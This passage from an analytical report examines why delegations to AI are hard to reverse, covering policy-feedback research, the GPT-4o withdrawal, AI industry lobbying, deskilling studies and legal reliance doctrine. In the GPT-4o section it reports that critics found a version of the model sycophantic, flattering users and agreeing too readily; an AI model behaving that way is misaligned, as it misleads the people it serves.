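Another limit of this evidence is that people may defend a benefit without defending the body that administers it. American pensioners defended their pensions, but it is much less clear that they would have defended the Social Security Administration if another body had offered to send the same cheques. In the invented city, most households want the rent supplement and care little about who approves it. A group has reason to defend the delegation itself only if it gains from having that particular decision maker. The student-loan lenders did, and so would the supplier of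 the software or a landlord who finds the new agency quicker than the old office. A typical delegation therefore probably acquires fewer defenders than the evidence from welfare programmes suggests.

### Older Americans and former soldiers

Older people were once the least politically active age group in the United States, and Social Security helped make them the most active. Campbell argues that the pension gave them money and free time, gave them a reason to follow politics by making their income visibly dependent on government, and gave interest groups an identifiable constituency to mobilise. Richer people take part more in most political activity, but poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to write, donate or vote with Social Security in mind. This supports a causal reading, since poorer pensioners depend more on the pension.

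Dependence does not always produce opposition to cuts. Lynch and Mikko Myrskylä studied eleven Western democracies and found that older people who relied more on public pensions were no more opposed to cutting them. General views about the welfare state predicted their answers better. The American result may therefore be due as much to the AARP and vote-seeking politicians as to the size of people's pensions.

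Mettler studied the GI Bill, the 1944 law that paid for the education of returning soldiers. Veterans who had used the benefit were later more active in politics and civic life than other veterans. The difference was greatest among those who would have been unlikely to attend college without it. Their education had given them skills and confidence, and many also felt they owed something to a country that had treated them well.

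This finding is often cited alongside the one on pensioners, but the veterans became active citizens in general rather than a lobby for student grants, since by then they had their degrees. A policy can therefore change people's political behaviour a great deal without creating a group that defends it. Some doubt remains about cause, because the veterans who chose to study may already have been more energetic than the rest, and research that looks back over a lifetime relies on people's memories of what they were like before.

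### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 extended Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, but some states refused to take part. This gave researchers something close to an experiment, because they could compare the change in opinion in states that expanded Medicaid with the change in those that did not. For example, if approval of the law rose by 8 points in the states that expanded and by 3 in the others, researchers would attribute 5 points to the expansion. This estimate is valid only if opinion would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is plausible but impossible to check directly.

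Michael Sances and Joshua Clinton used this method and found higher approval of the Affordable Care Act in states that had expanded Medicaid, but only after the 2016 election made the Republican promise of repeal credible. Approval rose when people stood to lose a benefit they already had. The largest increase came among adults under 65 with less education, the people the expansion was meant to help.

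Effects on voting were smaller and less consistent. Jake Haselswerdt found higher turnout where Medicaid had expanded, among both Republican opponents of the law and Democratic supporters. Oregon used a lottery in 2008 to choose who could apply for Medicaid, and Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that gaining Medicaid raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7 per cent, though the effect soon faded. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues later analysed all the insurance provisions of the 2010 law together and found only a small increase in turnout, which could have been due to chance.

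Econofact judged the law's feedback weak, because people did not recognise its most popular provisions and the new insurance marketplaces were complicated and reached fewer people than expected. Even so, the law survived in 2017, when the last repeal bill failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49. With a margin that small, even a weak constituency could have been decisive, but so could the Senate's rules, divisions among Republicans or one senator's decision. We cannot determine from studies of public opinion which of them was. That December Congress abolished the penalty for going without insurance, an unpopular part of the law that hardly anybody had an interest in defending.

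Congress increased the law's marketplace subsidies in 2021, and by 2025 more than 20 million people were buying insurance through the marketplaces. That year Congress passed a work requirement, to take effect by 2027, for many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion, and at the end of the year it let the subsidy increase expire. The core of the law remained in force in 2026. The subsidy increase had an expiry date, like the child payments of 2021, and in both cases millions of beneficiaries could not win the vote needed for renewal. Constituencies seem considerably better at stopping a change than at securing a renewal. If so, a delegation that ends automatically unless the council renews it should be much easier to take back than one the council has to repeal.

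### How large the effects are

Researchers tend to write up single cases because something interesting happened in them. Larsen (2019), in *Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics*, tried to correct for this by collecting every published quantitative study he could find of how specific policies affected individuals' political attitudes or behaviour. He found 65 studies containing 578 separate estimates.

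Most of the estimates that could be tested were not statistically significant. The median test statistic was 1.62, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Larsen could calculate a standardised effect, which puts results from different studies on the same scale, for 94 estimates. The average was 0.13 and the largest was 0.73. An effect of 0.13 means that when the policy measure changes by one standard deviation, the attitude or behaviour changes by 0.13 standard deviations. If nothing else were involved, the policy would account for less than 2 per cent of the differences between people (0.13 squared is about 0.017).

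Policies had larger effects on political participation than on general political attitudes, roughly 0.17 against 0.07 in the simplest comparison. Personal experience of a policy did not produce larger effects than merely living under it, which is surprising if dependence drives the effects. Most of the studies measured people only once, though feedback is supposed to develop over time.

The true average may be lower than 0.13, because the review covers only published work and journals tend to prefer clear results. But Larsen's average includes many policies that lacked the conditions for a strong constituency. He also counted only effects on individuals, so the review does not cover the lenders' lobbyists or the officials who protected Social Security. A delegation that the general public barely notices could still have powerful defenders among lobbyists and officials.

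Nearly all of this research struggles to separate a programme's effects from differences that already existed, because people in one programme often differ from people in another before they join. Statistical controls cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Researchers can solve this problem by using lotteries or sudden changes to make comparisons. Jowei Chen, for example, compared Floridians who had received hurricane relief with those whose claims the government had rejected, and found that the recipients were more likely to vote at the next election. But such studies measure effects over months or a few years, while the theory is mostly about decades.

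The other problem is that many studies, as Campbell puts it, "show the feed but not the back". They establish that a policy changed what people think or do, then assume that this change affected what later happened to the policy. That second effect is the one that matters for reversal, and the evidence for it still comes mostly from single cases such as the 1983 pension reform and the 2017 Senate vote.

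### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from its chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company changed course within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, and that some users had become attached to its agreeable, people-pleasing style.

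In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*, but this time the company went ahead. It explained that it had used the earlier complaints to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

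That share is small, but 1,000 people in every million could still add up to a large group for a company with hundreds of millions of users. It also understates how popular the model was among people who could use it, because after August 2025 only subscribers had access, and even they had to select it in place of the standard model. We also can't tell from it how many of the original protesters had come to prefer the newer models and how many had given up.

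GPT-4o's users met some of the conditions for an effective group unusually well. They all lost the model on the same day, knew which company had taken it away, and could find one another online within hours. Some felt the loss strongly. They also had no comfortable substitute in August, whereas for the February withdrawal OpenAI gave a date in advance and could point to models it had adjusted to suit them. But the group was small, had no lasting organisation that could bargain with OpenAI, and could threaten little beyond cancelling subscriptions.

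These users were a constituency in that they depended on something and acted together to keep it, but they acted as customers and had no vote over the company's decision. They also were not resisting a reversal of delegation, since OpenAI was replacing one model with another and people who disliked the change could keep using ChatGPT for the same purposes. The episode shows that people can become attached to a particular AI system within about fifteen months, strongly enough to win a concession, though the attachment may not protect the system for long. It is very weak evidence about whether they would fight to keep an AI system in charge of public decisions.

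The rent-supplement software would probably gain few defenders of this sort, since applicants see only a yes or a no and may not know that a machine produced it. A city-provided AI tutor or adviser that residents talk to every day would be more likely to gain them. Its users might also defend qualities that others consider faults. Critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and that agreeableness was part of what its admirers missed.

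OpenAI treated organisations differently from individuals. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says business and education customers can keep some older models for a limited transition period if their work relies on them. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models stay available to developers who connect to them through their own software. Such measures make a withdrawal less disruptive for the customers best placed to complain, and a city that wanted to end its own delegation could learn from this approach.

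### Suppliers with money to spend

If AI systems soon gain a constituency that depends on them, its most likely members are the companies that supply them. These companies have large, concentrated stakes, know what they would lose, and already have lobbyists. Several have begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million for the 2026 American midterm elections and opposes what it considers excessive regulation of AI. Meta set up political funds of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival AI developer, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours stronger safeguards.

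Those were initial sums, and final spending will not be known until after the November vote. The money is also aimed more at the general rules for AI companies than at any particular delegation, whereas the student lenders were defending a specific stream of fees. Still, a legislator who depends on such donations might hesitate to end a large government contract with a donor.

AI suppliers disagree about regulation, which should make them weaker on that issue than the student lenders were. Their interests may be closer when an organisation wants to take work back from AI. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future want different laws, but they all make money when more organisations use AI, and none has an obvious reason to help a council rehire its caseworkers.

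## Investments and skills that tie a government to an arrangement

A council that faced no lobby could still find a reversal expensive if its earlier spending brings benefits under the present arrangement and would bring none under another. It should take those benefits into account. People often explain the expense by saying that the council has "sunk costs", a phrase Pierson avoided. To economists, a sunk cost is money that nobody can get back, and it should not affect a decision because it is gone whatever the council decides.

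### What the city has already paid for

Spending of this kind is a specific investment. Suppose the invented city paid 4 million for a data link between its records and the delegate's eligibility system, and the link will work for another five years. The delegate charges 1 million a year. A housing office with its own caseworkers would cost 1.5 million to set up and 0.9 million a year to run. If we ignore interest and assume that the delegate and the office make equally good decisions, the costs over the next five years, in millions, are as follows.

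| Situation | Keep the delegate | Return to caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| The city has neither a link nor an office | 4.0 + 5.0 = 9.0 | 1.5 + 4.5 = 6.0 |
| The link already exists | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| The link exists, and the city could sell it for 1.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 − 1.2 = 4.8 |
| The link exists, but the delegate now charges 1.3 a year | 6.5 | 6.0 |

A city starting from nothing should choose caseworkers, but once it has built the link, it should keep the delegate, even though building the link was a mistake. The 4 million doesn't appear in the second row because the choice now depends on the city having a working link and no working office.

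The third row shows that equipment ties its owner down much less when it is useful elsewhere. If a neighbouring city would buy the link for 1.2 million, the council would do slightly better by selling it and leaving.

In the last row the council should leave, and a councillor who objects that this would waste the 4 million is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. In a debate, this objection can sound like the good argument for staying in the second row, since both begin with how much the city has spent. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the city had got the link for free. Staying would still be cheaper in the second row, and leaving would still be cheaper in the last. Even so, the fallacy can keep an arrangement going. A councillor who voted for the link may prefer letting the city overpay by half a million to explaining the purchase to voters, and that reluctance is part of P, the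 political cost.

A specific investment wears out, so after five years the city will need a new link and will face the choice in the first row again. But suppose the link has four parts, each costing 1 million, and one part needs replacing every fifteen months. A council that looks only as far as the next replacement would compare 2.25 million for staying with about 2.6 million for leaving, and would stay every time. It would pay 9 million every five years, while caseworkers would have cost 6 million for the first five years and 4.5 million for each five years after that.

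Other people also invest in the arrangement, as the charity volunteers did when they learned the delegate's procedures. The council wouldn't bear their losses if it took the authority back, so those losses affect its decision only if the people complain or the councillors care about them.

### What the city can no longer do

Capacity loss is the decline of a city's own ability to do a task. It makes leaving an arrangement more expensive even though the delegate has not improved, whereas a specific investment makes staying cheaper.

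Suppose that setting up the housing office would have cost 1.5 million while former caseworkers were still available, and costs 3 million once they have retired. Leaving then costs 7.5 million over five years instead of 6 million. The most the delegate can charge before the council would save money by leaving therefore rises from 1.2 million to 1.5 million a year for the same service.

Lost capacity is also harder to see than spending on equipment. The council voted for the data link, and its price is in the accounts, but it never voted to lose the ability to assess rent-supplement applications. When equipment wears out, the council has an occasion to reconsider the arrangement, but lost skills usually stay lost until somebody pays to rebuild them. The caseworkers were also best able to recognise a wrong refusal, so without them the council is less likely to learn of the delegate's mistakes.

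A city can lose capacity because experienced staff leave, because those who stay get out of practice, or because newcomers never learn the job. Most research on AI concerns people who stay, since researchers can compare how well those people work with and without AI.

### Doctors with and without the software

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of doctors' skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

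Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

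Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, a longer trend or a change in the kind of patient could explain some or all of the fall. The doctors were also still using the software for other patients during the same weeks, so the study shows how they worked when they switched back and forth, not how they would work without it.

What happens after the software is removed matters more for a reversal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

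| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors found polyps less often than before, five more often and two about as often. But the trial could easily have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23, which would be close to the Polish result, or a rise to about 31. Some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14. They had also had many more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

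Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the software, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

In both studies, a doctor still held the instrument, watched the screen and made the decision. A caseworker whose city has handed over its rent-supplement decisions doesn't get that practice, so full delegation would probably erode skills faster than these studies suggest.

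### Programmers who would rather not

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into a different difficulty. In August 2025 it began paying experienced open-source programmers $50 an hour to work on tasks from their own projects. The programmers submitted tasks in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Ten of the 57 participants had taken part in an earlier study that paid $150 an hour.

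The experiment went wrong because people did not want to work without AI. METR had more trouble recruiting and keeping programmers than before, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those it surveyed admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

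In the raw figures, AI cut the ten returning programmers' working time by 18 per cent, with a margin of error from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. For the new recruits, the cut was 4 per cent, with a margin from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. METR considered these figures very weak evidence of how much AI helped, because the missing tasks were probably the ones on which it would have helped most.

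METR did not test whether these people had become worse at programming unaided. It thought they were reluctant mainly because they expected more from AI than before, though the lower pay probably contributed. Their expectations may have been wrong, since tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI in METR's earlier study, and METR has found programmers' estimates of their own speed unreliable. But even if caseworkers keep their skills, reluctance can make a reversal more expensive, because a city may have to pay them more to decide cases by hand.

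Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 was an earlier test. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose, and Discover's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It* quotes the two economists as concluding that output recovered because people had regained access.

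The fall of a half is not a safe figure to cite, because Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper. The new version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), uses daily data on more than 36,000 users. After the ban, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The ban probably disrupted habits more than it exposed lost skills, because ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when Italy banned it, too short for a skilled programmer to forget much.

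The workarounds also complicate a reversal. A city could cancel its contract, rehire its caseworkers and later discover that they were pasting applications into a chatbot. The housing office would officially have its decisions back, but an AI system might still be making many of them.

### Six months to stop using Claude

In 2026 the American government ordered a much larger withdrawal. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies already using it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

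Even US defense officials who wanted to stop using Anthropic's AI quickly thought they might need half a year to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors had to stop doing business with Anthropic immediately. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that he also expected Anthropic to keep serving his department for up to six months while the department moved to another system. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

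Some agencies changed AI suppliers easily. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports that about 100 Treasury engineers who had been using Anthropic's products to write code switched to OpenAI's and Google's tools, without difficulty according to a spokesman. The State Department's internal chatbot already ran on models from several companies, so it could drop one company's models. By contrast, NASA had no obvious replacement model for its two chatbots, one of which was still being planned. The health department switched off a service that it had given to all its staff only in December.

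Contractors faced a more complicated task. In Mondaq's *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, a law firm warned that, besides changing vendors, they might have to certify that they were not using Claude on defence work, and disclose or undo work in which they had already used it.

Nearly all these accounts date from the first days or weeks and include no cost figures. Some come from agency spokesmen, who had an incentive to say that complying was easy.

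Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the department had unlawfully retaliated against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the department's exclusion of Claude under the other statute by two votes to one. The decision let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems, according to Huamani (2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

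In October the department told reporters that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. It did not say when it had finished, so the removal may have taken longer than the planned 180 days, which ended on 2 September.

Agencies mostly kept delegating work to AI. The Treasury's engineers went on giving the same kind of work to an AI system and changed only the supplier. The episode is evidence of how closely agencies were tied to one company, and several were tied quite loosely. Many had invested little that was specific to Claude. Under a government-wide deal, Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year, and the code and documents that staff produced with Claude were just as useful afterwards. We would learn far more about capacity loss if a government told an agency to stop using AI altogether for work it had delegated years earlier.

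### An equation in which checking erodes

The forty housing offices in the earlier example followed a formula of Arthur's, in which each user gets a fixed benefit plus a little extra for every other user. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, replaces the fixed benefit with one that depends on effort and can fall as more people delegate to AI:

U = P(n)/C + rn

Here U is what a user gets out of delegating, n is the number of people who delegate, P(n) is the quality of their results, C is the effort it takes them, and r is the gain from each of the other users. Delegation is attractive because it lowers C. But Hila assumes that P falls as n rises, because people who delegate check less and gradually lose the ability to check.

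In an invented case, 100 caseworkers can each work by hand or use an AI system. Work done by hand has quality 10 and takes effort 2. Work done with AI takes effort 1, and its quality is 10 minus 0.06 for every caseworker who uses AI. Each caseworker gets the quality of her work divided by the effort, plus 0.02 for everyone who works the same way, herself included. When all 100 work by hand, each gets 10/2 + 2 = 7. The first to delegate gets nearly 10, so the others have good reason to follow. Once all of them delegate, quality has dropped to 4 and each gets 4/1 + 2 = 6, less than when they started. But anyone who goes back to working by hand alone gets only 5.02, or 3.02 if her skills have faded and the quality of her unaided work has dropped from 10 to 6.

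The forty offices could also be stuck with a declining system, but in Hila's account delegation causes the decline. Hila assumes this fall in quality and offers no data for it, so the equation does not show that it happens. The formal condition has quality falling from the first user onwards, while the accompanying text allows it to rise at first and fall only past some threshold, in which case moderate use could be good for everybody. Hila also describes other possible outcomes, in which a stubborn minority keeps checking or institutions impose standards.

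The equation also leaves out time. If half the caseworkers stopped delegating, quality would recover at once, without the slow rebuilding of skills that makes capacity loss harmful. Dividing quality by effort is another strong assumption. It makes a caseworker who halves her effort as well off as one who doubles the quality of her decisions, but only better decisions help a household that would otherwise be wrongly refused.

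### The enrichment paradox

Time is central to the model in Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. It follows people's skill, H, and the share of the work that they delegate, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If everyone behaves alike, the equations are:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation gives the change in skill over time. People learn at a rate α, and they learn faster when they do more of the work themselves and already have some skill to build on. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill start learning. People forget at a rate β in proportion to how much they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, K, is greater than their own skill, and because others are delegating. γ and δ set the strength of these two effects.

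If the AI is better than the people using it, they delegate more and lose skill, which widens the gap and leads them to delegate still more. Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with varying behaviour and found that average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's capability, K, was below 0.80. Average skill fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and under 0.05 at 0.95. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where the drop was steepest. Their name for the effect comes from the paradox of enrichment, an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilises a population of predators and prey.

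The threshold comes from a simulation, and nobody has observed it. The simulation assumes, for instance, that AI can do about 70 per cent of the tasks and fails 5 per cent of the time. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing stays stable until K reaches 1. The simulated population collapses earlier because random variation pushes people out of that stable state. Changing the assumptions moved the threshold between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis that needs testing in long-term studies.

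Park and colleagues also tried to place real AI systems on the scale by dividing each model's scores on professional tests by those of human experts. The result was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both in March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. On this measure, GPT-4 had already passed the simulation's threshold of 0.85. But we have no independent reason to think that 0.85 on exams means the same thing as 0.85 in the simulation, and they accept that test scores may exaggerate real competence.

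The forgetting rates are based on limited data. For colonoscopy, Park and colleagues took the Polish fall of 21 per cent in twelve weeks and found the rate that would produce it, about 0.02 a week. They admit that the fit proves little, because any curve with one adjustable number can pass through one point. They describe the Polish fall as following the removal of AI, although the doctors still had it. They also treat the 38 per cent of airline pilots who failed a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill. Their education figure comes from students who practised with GPT-4 and then scored 17 per cent lower than others in an exam without it. Those students may never have learned the material, which is a danger for a city's future caseworkers but is different from forgetting.

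The Norwegian trial provides a rough check on the model. If skill decays at 0.02 a week, twenty weeks of complete delegation would remove about a third of a doctor's unaided detection rate. The experienced Norwegian doctors' rate went from 28.3 per cent to 27.2 after several months with the software. They had delegated only part of the job, and they may have relearned quickly once the software was removed. But quick relearning would count against the model's most alarming result, that people can hardly ever regain lost skills.

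Park and colleagues say that a society which delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They reason that relearning from nothing takes about 1/(αε), or 100/α when ε is 0.01. That looks too long given their first equation. Under that equation, a population that stops delegating completely would go from no skill to half of full skill in about 4.6/α, because each bit of skill speeds up further learning. Their simulations also suggest that recovery time depends less strongly on ε. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.25 cut recovery time by a factor of 2.8, while their formula implies a factor of 25.

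Recovery could still take centuries if people learn slowly enough. Fitting the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation, gave a learning rate of 0.013. If that is a yearly rate, getting back to half of full skill would take about 350 years. But the same fit gave a forgetting rate of 0.004, so people would lose only about 4 per cent of their skill over a decade of complete delegation. The model would produce both a rapid collapse and a recovery lasting centuries only if we combined rates from different kinds of work.

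One objection to the model is that people who delegate one task have more time to get better at another. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that total skill could rise slightly, as long as AI was good at only one of them. This does not make a reversal any easier, because housing officers who have become excellent at advising tenants still have to relearn how to assess an application.

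The model also leaves out teachers from outside the population. The invented city could hire caseworkers from a town that had never delegated its decisions, and might have a working office again within a year or two. If every town in the region had delegated at about the same time, it would have nobody to hire.

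## Reliance interests: when expectations count against reversal

Suppose the invented city can pay for a new housing office and has found caseworkers to hire. A landlord may still object that ending the delegation now would be unfair, because he converted two flats for the kind of tenant the delegate approves. He is claiming a reliance interest, meaning that he made commitments because he reasonably expected the arrangement to continue.

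Many residents expect the delegate to be there next year, but that expectation becomes a reliance interest only if they have acted on it, for example by signing a lease or turning down a job. A property right is stronger and doesn't depend on anyone's plans. If the city takes a man's house to build a road, it has to pay him even if he had no plans for the house. People with a reliance interest usually get a hearing, sometimes a delay and only occasionally money.

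Reliance is also different from political influence. A tenant who never votes adds nothing to P, the political cost of a reversal. But she may have given up a cheaper flat because of the delegate's decision, and she may have a better claim than a supplier with a team of lobbyists.

### When an agency changes its policy

In a 2025 case about flavoured e-cigarettes, the Supreme Court repeated that American agencies may change their policies as long as they give a reasoned explanation, show that they know they are changing position, and consider "serious reliance interests".

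The best-known application is the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department began letting unauthorised immigrants who had come to the United States as children apply for two years' protection from deportation. Those it accepted could also work legally, and about 700,000 people took up the offer. The first Trump administration decided to end the programme, saying it was illegal. Quimbee's *The DACA Case* explains that by then many recipients had started careers or enrolled in college on the assumption that nobody would deport them.

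Nobody in the case denied that the department could end the programme. *(Chief Justice) Roberts' Rules of Reliance* (Fishman, 2023), a critical account of the ruling, quotes the Chief Justice as saying that the dispute was about the procedure. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the department had acted arbitrarily. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020), the department should have addressed whether anyone had legitimately relied on the programme, and considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the benefits that came with it.

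The department could still try again with a better explanation, so reliance delayed the change but did not rule it out. Even a delay can matter a great deal to someone halfway through a degree.

The government had argued that nobody could rely on the programme because its founding memorandum said it conferred no substantive rights and ran for only two years at a time. The Court answered that such disclaimers affect the strength of any reliance but do not automatically rule it out, and that the department had to weigh them.

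The e-cigarette makers had a weaker case. They argued that the Food and Drug Administration had led them to expect one test for approving their products and then applied another. The National Law Review reports that the unanimous Court thought a lower court had read too much into ambiguous guidance that was full of caveats. The Court also held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025). So a company that acts on its own prediction of what an agency will do has a weaker claim than a student with an official letter covering the next two years.

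### Promises in English and European law

English judges decide similar cases under the doctrine of legitimate expectation. In 1984 the British government banned staff at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency, from belonging to national trade unions, without consulting them first. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that the staff could normally have expected consultation because the government had regularly consulted them. The staff still lost, because the judges accepted that the government had not consulted them for reasons of national security.

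The Court of Appeal went further in 1999. A health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and a few other severely disabled patients that they could live in a purpose-built home, Mardon House, for as long as they chose, but it later decided to close the home. The court held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. It gave weight to how much the promise mattered to a few people and to the likelihood that keeping it would cost the authority only money. English courts don't always require a person to have acted on a promise, though it helps the person's case if they did.

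The classic case in European Union law concerns Mulder, a Dutch farmer who accepted a payment to stop delivering milk for five years. When he wanted to start again in 1984, new rules allocated the right to produce milk according to how much each farm had delivered in an earlier year, and Mulder had delivered none. In 1988 the Court of Justice ruled that the authorities could not shut him out for having joined their own scheme. However, the court does not protect traders against changes that a prudent trader could have foreseen.

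None of these cases protected a delegate. The students wanted to stay in the country, Coughlan wanted to stay in her home, and Mulder wanted to sell milk. None of them cared which official decided. People who rely on a delegate's decisions may similarly have no claim to keep the delegate.

### Congress's reliance on a precedent

American courts also consider reliance before they overrule their own decisions. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, from dismissal without a specific cause such as neglect of duty. Congress later created many other agencies with similar protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities.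 Slaughter sued.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled whatever was left of the 1935 decision. The ruling removed the delegate's protection from the president but did not reverse a delegation, since the FTC keeps its powers. Still, it contains an unusually direct argument about whose reliance should count.

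Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, considered the quality of the old decision's reasoning, its consistency with other cases, its workability, and reliance, and thought all four favoured overruling it. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the precedent when it created agencies insulated from the president. Roberts replied, "That is precisely the problem." In his view, an agency insulated from the president is still political and tends to be more obedient to Congress. He concluded that Congress had been relying on the precedent to gain power for itself, which he did not consider a legitimate kind of reliance.

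He compared this with adverse possession, the rule that someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. He wrote that no branch of government can acquire power this way if the Constitution gives that power to another branch. He also said that the dissenters had overlooked the American people's own reliance on the constitutional system, in which voters know whom to blame when officials use power badly.

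This last point restates Roberts's view of what the Constitution requires. That may be a good reason to overrule the precedent, but it isn't a reliance interest in the ordinary sense. Roberts did not describe anyone who changed their plans because they expected presidents to control the FTC, and for ninety years that expectation would have been wrong.

Justice Sotomayor's dissent offered more evidence of actual reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives added the same protection to its bill for the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, and cited the case as its reason. Sotomayor also argued that the rest of an agency's design depends on the protection. A rule that both parties must have seats means little if a president can dismiss everybody from the other party.

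She also accused the majority of getting the doctrine backwards. Reliance matters only when a precedent may be wrong, because a court that thinks a precedent is right has no need to ask who relied on it. If a precedent's error made reliance on it illegitimate, reliance could never be a reason to keep it.

That is a strong objection to the sweeping version of the majority's argument. It doesn't defeat a narrower version, in which an institution can't cite its own gain in power as a reason to keep that power, but private people who planned around the same precedent still have a claim. Roberts seems to have taken this narrower view in the immigration case, where he required the department to consider recipients' reliance on a programme even though the Court had not decided whether the programme was lawful. But those recipients were private people, and Sotomayor argued in 2026 that ordinary Americans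 and regulated companies had relied on independent agencies too. Roberts replied only that voters have an interest in knowing whom to blame. Sotomayor's argument was rather general here, because she said that companies had organised their affairs around impartial agencies but didn't describe any particular company that had.

The ruling may also make some delegations harder to take back. Congress gave these agencies their powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them. If Congress now passes a bill to withdraw a power, the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house. Presidents could always veto such bills, but they now have more reason to because they control more of the power. Sotomayor wrote that Congress has little hope of reining in the executive branch that the decision creates. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Justice Gorsuch,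 who agreed with the majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much authority if it had foreseen the decision.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

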